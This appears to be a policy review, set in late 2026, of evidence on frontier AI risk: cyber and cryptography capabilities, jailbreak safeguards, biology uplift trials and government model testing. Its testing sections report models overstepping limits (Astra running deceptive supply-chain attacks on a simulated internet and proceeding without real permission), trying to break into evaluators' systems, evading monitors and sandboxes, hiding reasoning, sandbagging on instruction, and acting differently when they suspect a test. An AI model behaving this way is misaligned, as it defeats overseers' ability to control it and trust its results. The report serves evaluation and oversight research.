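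Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing its model as too powerful to sell. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the claims with the results of about fifteen public hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute found, however, that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

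The restricted release gave defenders time to repair flaws before rival models appeared. These repairs reduce the harm that later models can do, including models Anthropic does not control. But flaws that Mythos Preview finds and nobody fixes will still be there when attackers have a similar model.

Anthropic did not intend the restriction to last. When it announced plans to expand the project, it wrote that releasing such abilities to everyone would require very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. In June it released Fable 5 to the general public, and in October it began offering security professionals three levels of vetted access to its most capable models and blocking fewer of their requests. Within six months, a programme limited to a few dozen chosen organizations had opened applications to any qualified security team.

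### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly reported them to the US government. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

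This secrecy makes the findings hard to weigh, but people who have been briefed offer some confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). US agencies said on December 2 that the discoveries affected some systems "currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Neither government said AI had broken the encryption people rely on.

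It is less clear how close the companies might be to breaking encryption. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that they had not done so but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US government had asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed. The joint statement mentions tighter security and restricted access to the findings, but no pause. It argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

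The trend is easier to see. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances its researchers made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a newer method for signing digital documents. The other was a better attack on a deliberately simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, but just over four months later governments were responding to weaknesses in cryptography that people use.

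Weaknesses of this kind are also unusually hard to repair. A company can usually fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but these weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so the method has to be replaced wherever it is used. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography because they were designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Organizations with older equipment and smaller security teams will presumably take longer. Even a successful switch would not protect messages already sent, since anyone who had recorded them in encrypted form could read them once a practical attack existed.

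The new methods may also have weaknesses. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, and the joint statement describes it as unrelated to the other discoveries. So far, this is a reason to keep testing the replacements rather than to delay adopting them.

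The warnings went badly. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of seemingly contradictory messages that confused even security experts, while the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. The government and the companies then issued coordinated statements to calm people. This was a low-stakes mistake of the kind a rehearsal period should expose, because nobody yet had a practical attack when officials learned how difficult it is to announce such a discovery.

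The episode can be read as a success for early testing, because the companies looked for a dangerous ability before releasing the models, found it, and gave defenders a chance to act first. But that depended on the companies making the discovery before anyone hostile did. The weaknesses already existed, and safeguards on Claude or GPT-6 cannot stop a researcher elsewhere from finding them.

### Do the safeguards keep the stakes low?

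The case that Astra's release raised the stakes is straightforward. OpenAI defined Critical in advance as an exceptionally dangerous level, found that a model had reached it, and put a version of that model on general sale two days later. Few people would call the disasters on OpenAI's list to prevent small or recoverable, since they include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

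OpenAI's capability results describe Astra as it behaves with Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted defenders more freedom. Other users get a much more restricted version. OpenAI asked Astra to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, which defenders need to judge how serious the flaw is. Astra completed 92% of these tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% without it. This gap is the best evidence that a model can have a dangerous ability that most of its users cannot use.

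This evidence is only good if users can't get around the restrictions. OpenAI tested this with a set of jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of those about hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison somewhat overstates it because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar tricks.

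Even 91.5% would not be enough by itself. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and one success may not be much use to someone planning a long attack. The test also covered the model alone, without the filters that check its answers or the systems that flag and suspend suspicious accounts. Four outside firms tested the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has since addressed them.

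Refusals also help little if the model itself starts an attack. To prevent that, OpenAI relies on training Astra to respect limits and on monitors that read its reasoning and actions. The monitors run while the model is acting, so it can do harm before they stop it, and they cannot automatically pause some kinds of session. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary tests, but the model became both more dangerous and harder to monitor.

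The other main argument that the stakes are under control is that OpenAI has been willing to slow down. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the monitoring detects a likely serious breach, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to doing so once a model reached Critical.

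A real accident, rather than the threshold, seems to have prompted the two-week pause, the best-known part of the slowdown. In September OpenAI explained that the pause had followed an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Astra was not involved. The threshold did lead OpenAI to suspend work on Astra after August 7 if that work did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also concluded that its framework was too narrow and promised to revise it, so the company was still correcting its rules while it prepared to release its first Critical model.

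The slowdown was also short, with less than four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that neither was stopping. Outsiders did not visibly force the delay. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the government "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). VandeHei later reported that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the government had rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government also acts as a check on releases, but people outside the process cannot observe it well enough to learn from it.

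The two readings are compatible if we separate how likely a failure is from how bad it would be. Refusals, filters and vetting mostly make a failure less likely. Christiano's definition of low stakes depends on the most damage a failure can do before someone corrects it, and Astra's abilities have probably increased that. A gap in its safeguards could do far more damage than the same gap would have done in 2025, even if OpenAI is now much better at preventing gaps. The first sign that the low-stakes window is closing has therefore appeared in hacking. Astra's release alone does not establish the second sign, which is people using the ability without safeguards.

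Repairing software, by contrast, reduces the damage that a successful attacker can do. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter that urged people to use this "defenders' window" and predicted more numerous and more complicated AI-assisted attacks within months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). But the safeguards that keep Astra from attackers also slow repairs. OpenAI acknowledged that they would block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported, and it opened the model's most advanced hacking abilities to only a small group of testers at first. Defenders who wait for access have less time to fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model, perhaps one that anyone can download.

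## Experiments on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps people make biological weapons, so they ask volunteers to write plans that nobody will carry out, or to practise similar techniques on harmless material. Researchers use both methods to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with other resources such as an internet search.

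These experiments are the most direct public evidence on whether models have crossed Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biological thresholds. Novices with AI have done much better than novices without it in several written tests, but they were no more likely to finish the work in the only large laboratory trial published so far.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people with little training in biology and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. If participants chose their own group, the more able or motivated might choose AI, and the researchers could mistake that difference for the effect of the AI. The first group has internet access because a chatbot's correct instructions add little if a novice would have found them in an online textbook anyway.

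Both groups get the same task and amount of time. Experts score the results without knowing who used AI, so that their expectations cannot affect the scores. The AI group often gets a model with some safeguards switched off, because the researchers want to know how much it could help someone who had bypassed them.

A written plan is quick to produce and score, but a high score only means that an expert thinks the plan would work. Laboratory work has an observable result, such as whether the cells survive. Even with correct instructions, a beginner can fail because they have never handled the equipment and cannot tell a healthy sample from a spoiled one.

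### Written plans

Early studies found little effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the AI models of summer 2023 and some with only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, which means chance could easily explain the gap between the groups.

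OpenAI published a larger study in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Those who used GPT-4 answered questions about creating a biological threat slightly more accurately, by an average of 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar exercise by Meta, in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found no significant uplift from using Llama 3 and judged that releasing it carried little additional risk. Because Llama 3 is an open-weight model, Meta could not have recalled it if the study had missed a risk.

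By May 2025 the differences had grown. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Gupta and colleagues list the ratio as 2.53. The groups were small, and a high-scoring plan can still contain a mistake that would make it fail in practice. But the result contributed to Anthropic's precautionary decision that month.

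The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, reported the clearest effect. Novices using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9. Even the bottom of that range is a large effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

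People can easily misread the figure, though. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 5 people in 100 succeed, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 0.247, and to turn odds back into a success rate, we divide them by one plus themselves: 0.247 / 1.247 is about 20%. The success rate has therefore risen fourfold. If 40 people in 100 succeed without AI, the same odds ratio raises the rate to 76%, which is less than double. (It could not be 4.7 times as high, because that would be 188%.)

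| Assumed success rate with internet only | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Range for 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | Increase in the success rate at 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% | 4.0 times |
| 40% | 76% | 65% to 84% | 1.9 times |

Both baselines are invented. They describe rather different dangers, because most novices fail even with AI in one case and most succeed in the other.

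*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from early 2026, had a similar result to AISI's. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve on paper or a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). But only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice problems, and another 47 with programming experience did the rest. An unusually able or careless person in such a small group could affect many of the answers.

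Amazon's results were less alarming. In a study published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked novices with at most part of a degree in the relevant subject to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as instructions written by an expert, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. They had decided in advance to count only effects that were both statistically significant and reasonably large, so a real but modest effect in biology might not have counted.

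Gupta and colleagues also had some participants write a plan without AI on one day and revise it with AI on the next. This is a realistic way to use a chatbot, but no comparison group revised their plans without AI, so any improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra time.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. It assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, without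 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and they could try as often as they liked. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Active Site treated the middle three as the core of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff testing them could not tell which group each came from.

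Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The trial therefore did not show an advantage for AI on the main measure Active Site had chosen in advance.

The results for growing cells were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a 69% success rate, compared with 55% for the internet group, and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because access to AI may have affected who kept coming.

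Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86%.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These leads are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that AI helped people get started and get further. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as a positive trend.

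### Why good plans did not become finished work

One explanation is that laboratory work needs skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

But bad advice also contributed to the failures. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a catalogue, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that most people in the AI group had done this correctly and then failed at the bench. Of the 60 who requested materials, 56 had asked for the right ones, but only 12 eventually succeeded.

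Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different conclusion after researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so we can't assume that the others would have done equally well with better advice. But choosing fragments requires no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong answers about which ones to use.

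Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that it is unwise to rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. Their argument is based on the experience of SecureBio's scientists, not on an experiment. The Active Site trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, although this skill was thought to depend heavily on learning from a mentor. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, so skills that are easy to learn one at a time may be much harder to combine.

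Novices may also be bad at getting help from AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographing struggling cells might have been easier than describing them well. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. In the computer-based study of early 2026, AI models working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good answers or made them worse.

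An expert can spot a chatbot's wrong answers and ask it better questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for planning gene editing that helped junior researchers carry out successful experiments. These researchers already had laboratory experience, though some of the work was new to them. A chatbot of little use to a complete beginner could therefore be valuable to someone with a year or two of training.

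AI may also help novices with lab work, not only with planning. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", but we would need a comparison group to know how many could have succeeded without it.

### What the null result rules out

The trial's failure to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. Active Site had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people in total succeeded, so a few lucky or unlucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

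The trial does rule out a very large effect under the conditions it tested. On the core tasks, the 95% interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about 0.25 to 2.6 times the internet group's rate, which was 6.6%. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the work by 4.7, as it did for written protocols in AISI's study, about 19 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. The models of mid-2025 almost certainly helped novices less with this laboratory work than AISI's result for written protocols would suggest.

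The trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. It measured the average effect on 77 paid volunteers, so it provides little evidence about the rare person who is capable, patient and determined to do harm. The effect on such a person matters more to public safety than the average. The trial also provides no evidence about experts. The biologists OpenAI tested seemed to gain more from GPT-4 than the students did, though the difference may have been due to chance.

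A real attacker might find the work easier or harder than the trial's participants did. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the results into one project. An attacker would have none of these advantages and would also have to avoid being noticed. But an attacker could study at home, ask other people for help and continue for longer than eight weeks, all of which the trial prevented. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that we do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

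It is also unclear how much danger a given amount of uplift would add. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is a guess, but it is a reminder that laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

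### The missing trials of newer models

Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had also received access to a newer model, GPT-5, in the fifth week of the trial.

Newer models would probably do better. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants. The 2025 models were also much more likely to fail when a question was badly written, which is a particular problem for novices. These comparisons concern the quality of the models' answers, so they don't show that people would succeed more often in the lab, but they weaken the argument that the 2025 trial is a good guide to the present.

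The few trials with 2026 models have tested only written work. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a biological planning task when they used AI, compared with 0.37 when they used only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully viable. This suggests that AI helps experts substantially, but the novice thresholds do not cover them.

In a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Half used Reflection's own model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. This is some evidence that the stakes remain low, because nearly all of the novices failed even on paper. But the groups were tiny, and a grading scheme that gives almost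 everyone zero cannot detect small improvements. The trial also had no group using only the internet, so it measured how much Beam would add to the danger from Kimi K3, not how much AI helps novices.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some. So no published laboratory experiment can confirm or contradict Anthropic's September finding on the amateur threshold.

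Such trials are slow and expensive. Righetti wrote in an essay for METR (2026) that the Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took about a year of work. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and recommends a new trial every six months. Even at that rate, many results would be about models that developers had already replaced. GovAI's version of the essay therefore also recommends that companies develop their safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them, which matters more for the low-stakes window than how often trials are run.

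## Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can test new models faster than researchers can run trials with volunteers. Unlike developers, they have no model to sell, and they can give rival companies' models the same tasks. Most of the public evidence comes from Britain's AISI, which also ran the study of novices writing virus protocols. Its American counterpart has published much less.

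### Who tests, and on what terms

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was founded in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. According to the UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), AISI tests models before and after release and gives its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards.

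AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. They let it use a model through an API, which lets testers send requests without holding a copy of the model. Sometimes they give it access before release, or with different safeguards from those the public will get. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

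The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported that CAISI's tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers. By October 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The institute is still industry's main contact in government for testing, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

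The United States also has a newer programme for testing models' hacking abilities. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a way to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported on August 4, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that officials had finished by the deadline. The tests are meant to take place before a model is widely released, but companies can decline to take part.

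A voluntary testing scheme works least well for careless developers, who most need testing and are also the most likely to refuse it. But companies may have less freedom in practice than the scheme's voluntary status implies, if VandeHei's report that the government has rejected unreleased models is correct.

### How a test runs

The simplest tests are written exams. AISI has a set of more than 280 open-ended questions on biology and another on chemistry, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. It developed them privately, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. People with doctorates or similar experience answered the same questions to provide a baseline. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task and averages the success rates across tasks, so that one lucky answer has little effect on the result.

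Longer work by a model, such as a laboratory protocol, has to be graded, so other AI models score it out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI checked this scale by trying some of the protocols in a real laboratory.

To test hacking ability, AISI connects the model to software tools and lets it act for many steps without help. Some tests take place in a cyber range, a practice network where the model must find a series of hidden pieces of text, each marking a further stage of an attack. The score depends a good deal on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. After AISI spent two weeks improving one scaffold, the same model scored nearly ten percentage points higher.

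These tests may exaggerate the danger because practice tasks are tidier than real ones. AISI warns that success in a controlled test may not carry over to settings where cost, delays and the difficulty of fitting systems together get in the way. The tests may also understate what a model can do, because AISI often cannot retrain the models it tests, does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build a special scaffold. A determined attacker might do all three. The scores are therefore better for comparing models with their predecessors than for predicting how much harm someone could do with a model.

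### Results up to the end of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. They had improved in every field it tested.

| Test | Earlier result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% success |
| Hacking tasks for an expert | No successes | First successes |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score in 2022 | Up to 60% above it |
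| Advice on failed experiments | First score above the experts' in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above it |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Below 5% success in early 2023 | Above 60% success for two models |

An apprentice here has one to three years' professional experience, and an expert has at least ten. AISI reported that in 2025 a model completed expert-level tasks for the first time, which does not show that models can do so reliably.

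The biology figures are easy to misread because they are relative to the experts' own scores, which were low. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher is about 61% (0.38 × 1.6). Similarly, a score "almost 90% above" the experts' 44% on failed biology experiments is about 83%. The best models clearly knew more than the specialists who took the same exam, but still got more than a third of the biology questions wrong.

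The models also did much worse when they had to combine several steps. AISI asked them to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases even when nobody told them which ones to look for, but they struggled to finish the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still thought their help might cut the work from weeks to days. On the practice network, models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages of an attack but seldom the other two.

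The self-replication result has the same weakness. To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to get money and computing power, move a copy onto the new machines and keep it running there unnoticed. AISI tested these steps separately, with tasks such as passing a financial company's identity checks. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep their access. Even a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

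AISI also looked for signs that models were trying to do any of this unprompted, and found no evidence of attempts to replicate. To check for *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test), it ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. The monitor found no models reasoning about sandbagging, although some models can sandbag when told to. In a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently.

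By late 2025, models had many of the separate skills that a serious attack would need but could rarely combine them. So the first sign that the low-stakes period is ending, the existence of a dangerous ability, was only partly present. AISI's results are stronger evidence than a developer's own claims because AISI applied the same tests to many companies' models. But AISI did not name the models or publish the details of its most sensitive tests, so outsiders have to trust its account.

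### Tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos

In its published tests of 2026 models, AISI pays more attention to what the models do when nobody has asked them to cause harm. OpenAI summarises AISI's results from one of these tests in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The test covers supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. AISI designed it after models had attacked real open-source projects in this way.

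AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Other AI models simulated the internet so that Astra could not harm anyone, but the access appeared to be real and switched on by accident. AISI then watched whether Astra would stay within the challenge or attack targets on the simulated internet.

In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions of this kind, including supply-chain attacks. It first made useful contributions to an open-source project to win the developers' trust, invented identities to deceive them, and wrote harmful code for the project. The instructions in those runs did not mention the internet. When AISI changed them to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500 (0.4%).

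In a set of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its written reasoning what the challenge allowed, and often broke those limits anyway, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the 60 cases. It asked the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after only automated replies, some of which it had recognised as automated.

AISI designed the situation to elicit these attacks, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. Encouragingly, a clear instruction prevented nearly all of the attacks, reducing the rate to 0.4%. But whoever sets the task has to foresee the problem to write that instruction, and people drafting early rules face the same difficulty. AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being told to, and found no cases.

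AISI has also studied whether monitors like those OpenAI uses for Astra, which read a model's reasoning and actions, could catch misbehavior. In May 2026 AISI published a paper on how such oversight might weaken. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

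One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. A monitor cannot read a plan that a model works out without writing anything, so AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve that way, based on how long a human would need. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's estimate for Astra as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

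AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 more directly, by asking it to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried. No earlier model had reached 15%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

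These results concern the ability to evade a monitor, since AISI had asked for the escape. They fit AISI's earlier finding that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-protected networks by itself. The 2026 models still failed against strong defences, but they got past weak defences that had mostly stopped their predecessors.

The American institute does not appear to have published results for Astra or any Claude Mythos model. NIST reports that it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. Testers do not need the developer's permission to examine an open-weight model, but the developer can no longer withhold the model if the results are bad.

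### When models suspect a test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model acts as it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Considering the possibility is weaker than being convinced of it, but a model that does so this often is hard to test without it suspecting a test.

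How often Astra showed awareness of being tested varied with the test. When OpenAI had it redo ordinary coding tasks from the company's own staff, its reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was under 1% in the original work, so the re-creation was not perfectly convincing. In its own scenarios, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found rates of 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. All the awareness figures count only suspicions that a model writes down.

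Models may behave better when they think they are being watched, but OpenAI has some evidence that this doesn't fully explain Astra's good results. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model voiced such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. Astra often considered that AISI's supply-chain scenario might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the 60 cases are weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI did not know how much this mattered and was running further experiments. But it noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that is often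 tested may come to treat real systems as part of a test.

A related problem with tests of ability is that a model could hide what it can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform.

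There is no evidence that Astra does this without instructions. But when AISI found no deliberate underperformance in 2,700 records in 2025, it used a monitor that looked for models reasoning openly about it. The same result from this check would be much less reassuring for a model like Astra.

Cheating distorts scores in the opposite direction, by making a model look more capable than it is. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. During the test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI now uses a monitor to look for cheating, and treats the number of cases the monitor finds as a minimum.

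### Whether the results come in time

AISI's findings used to reach the public slowly. A model first beat the experts on AISI's biology questions in early 2024, but AISI did not publish its first overall account of such trends until December 2025. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Officials could have used the findings long before independent researchers or foreign legislators saw them.

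Publication has since become much faster. AISI published some of its results on Astra when the model came out in September 2026, and its results on Mythos 5.2 within weeks of that model's launch. Results published this quickly can show legislators which dangers are growing. But a rule that depends on a particular model's result, such as a ban on releasing models that fail a test, would work only if regulators saw the results privately before publication.

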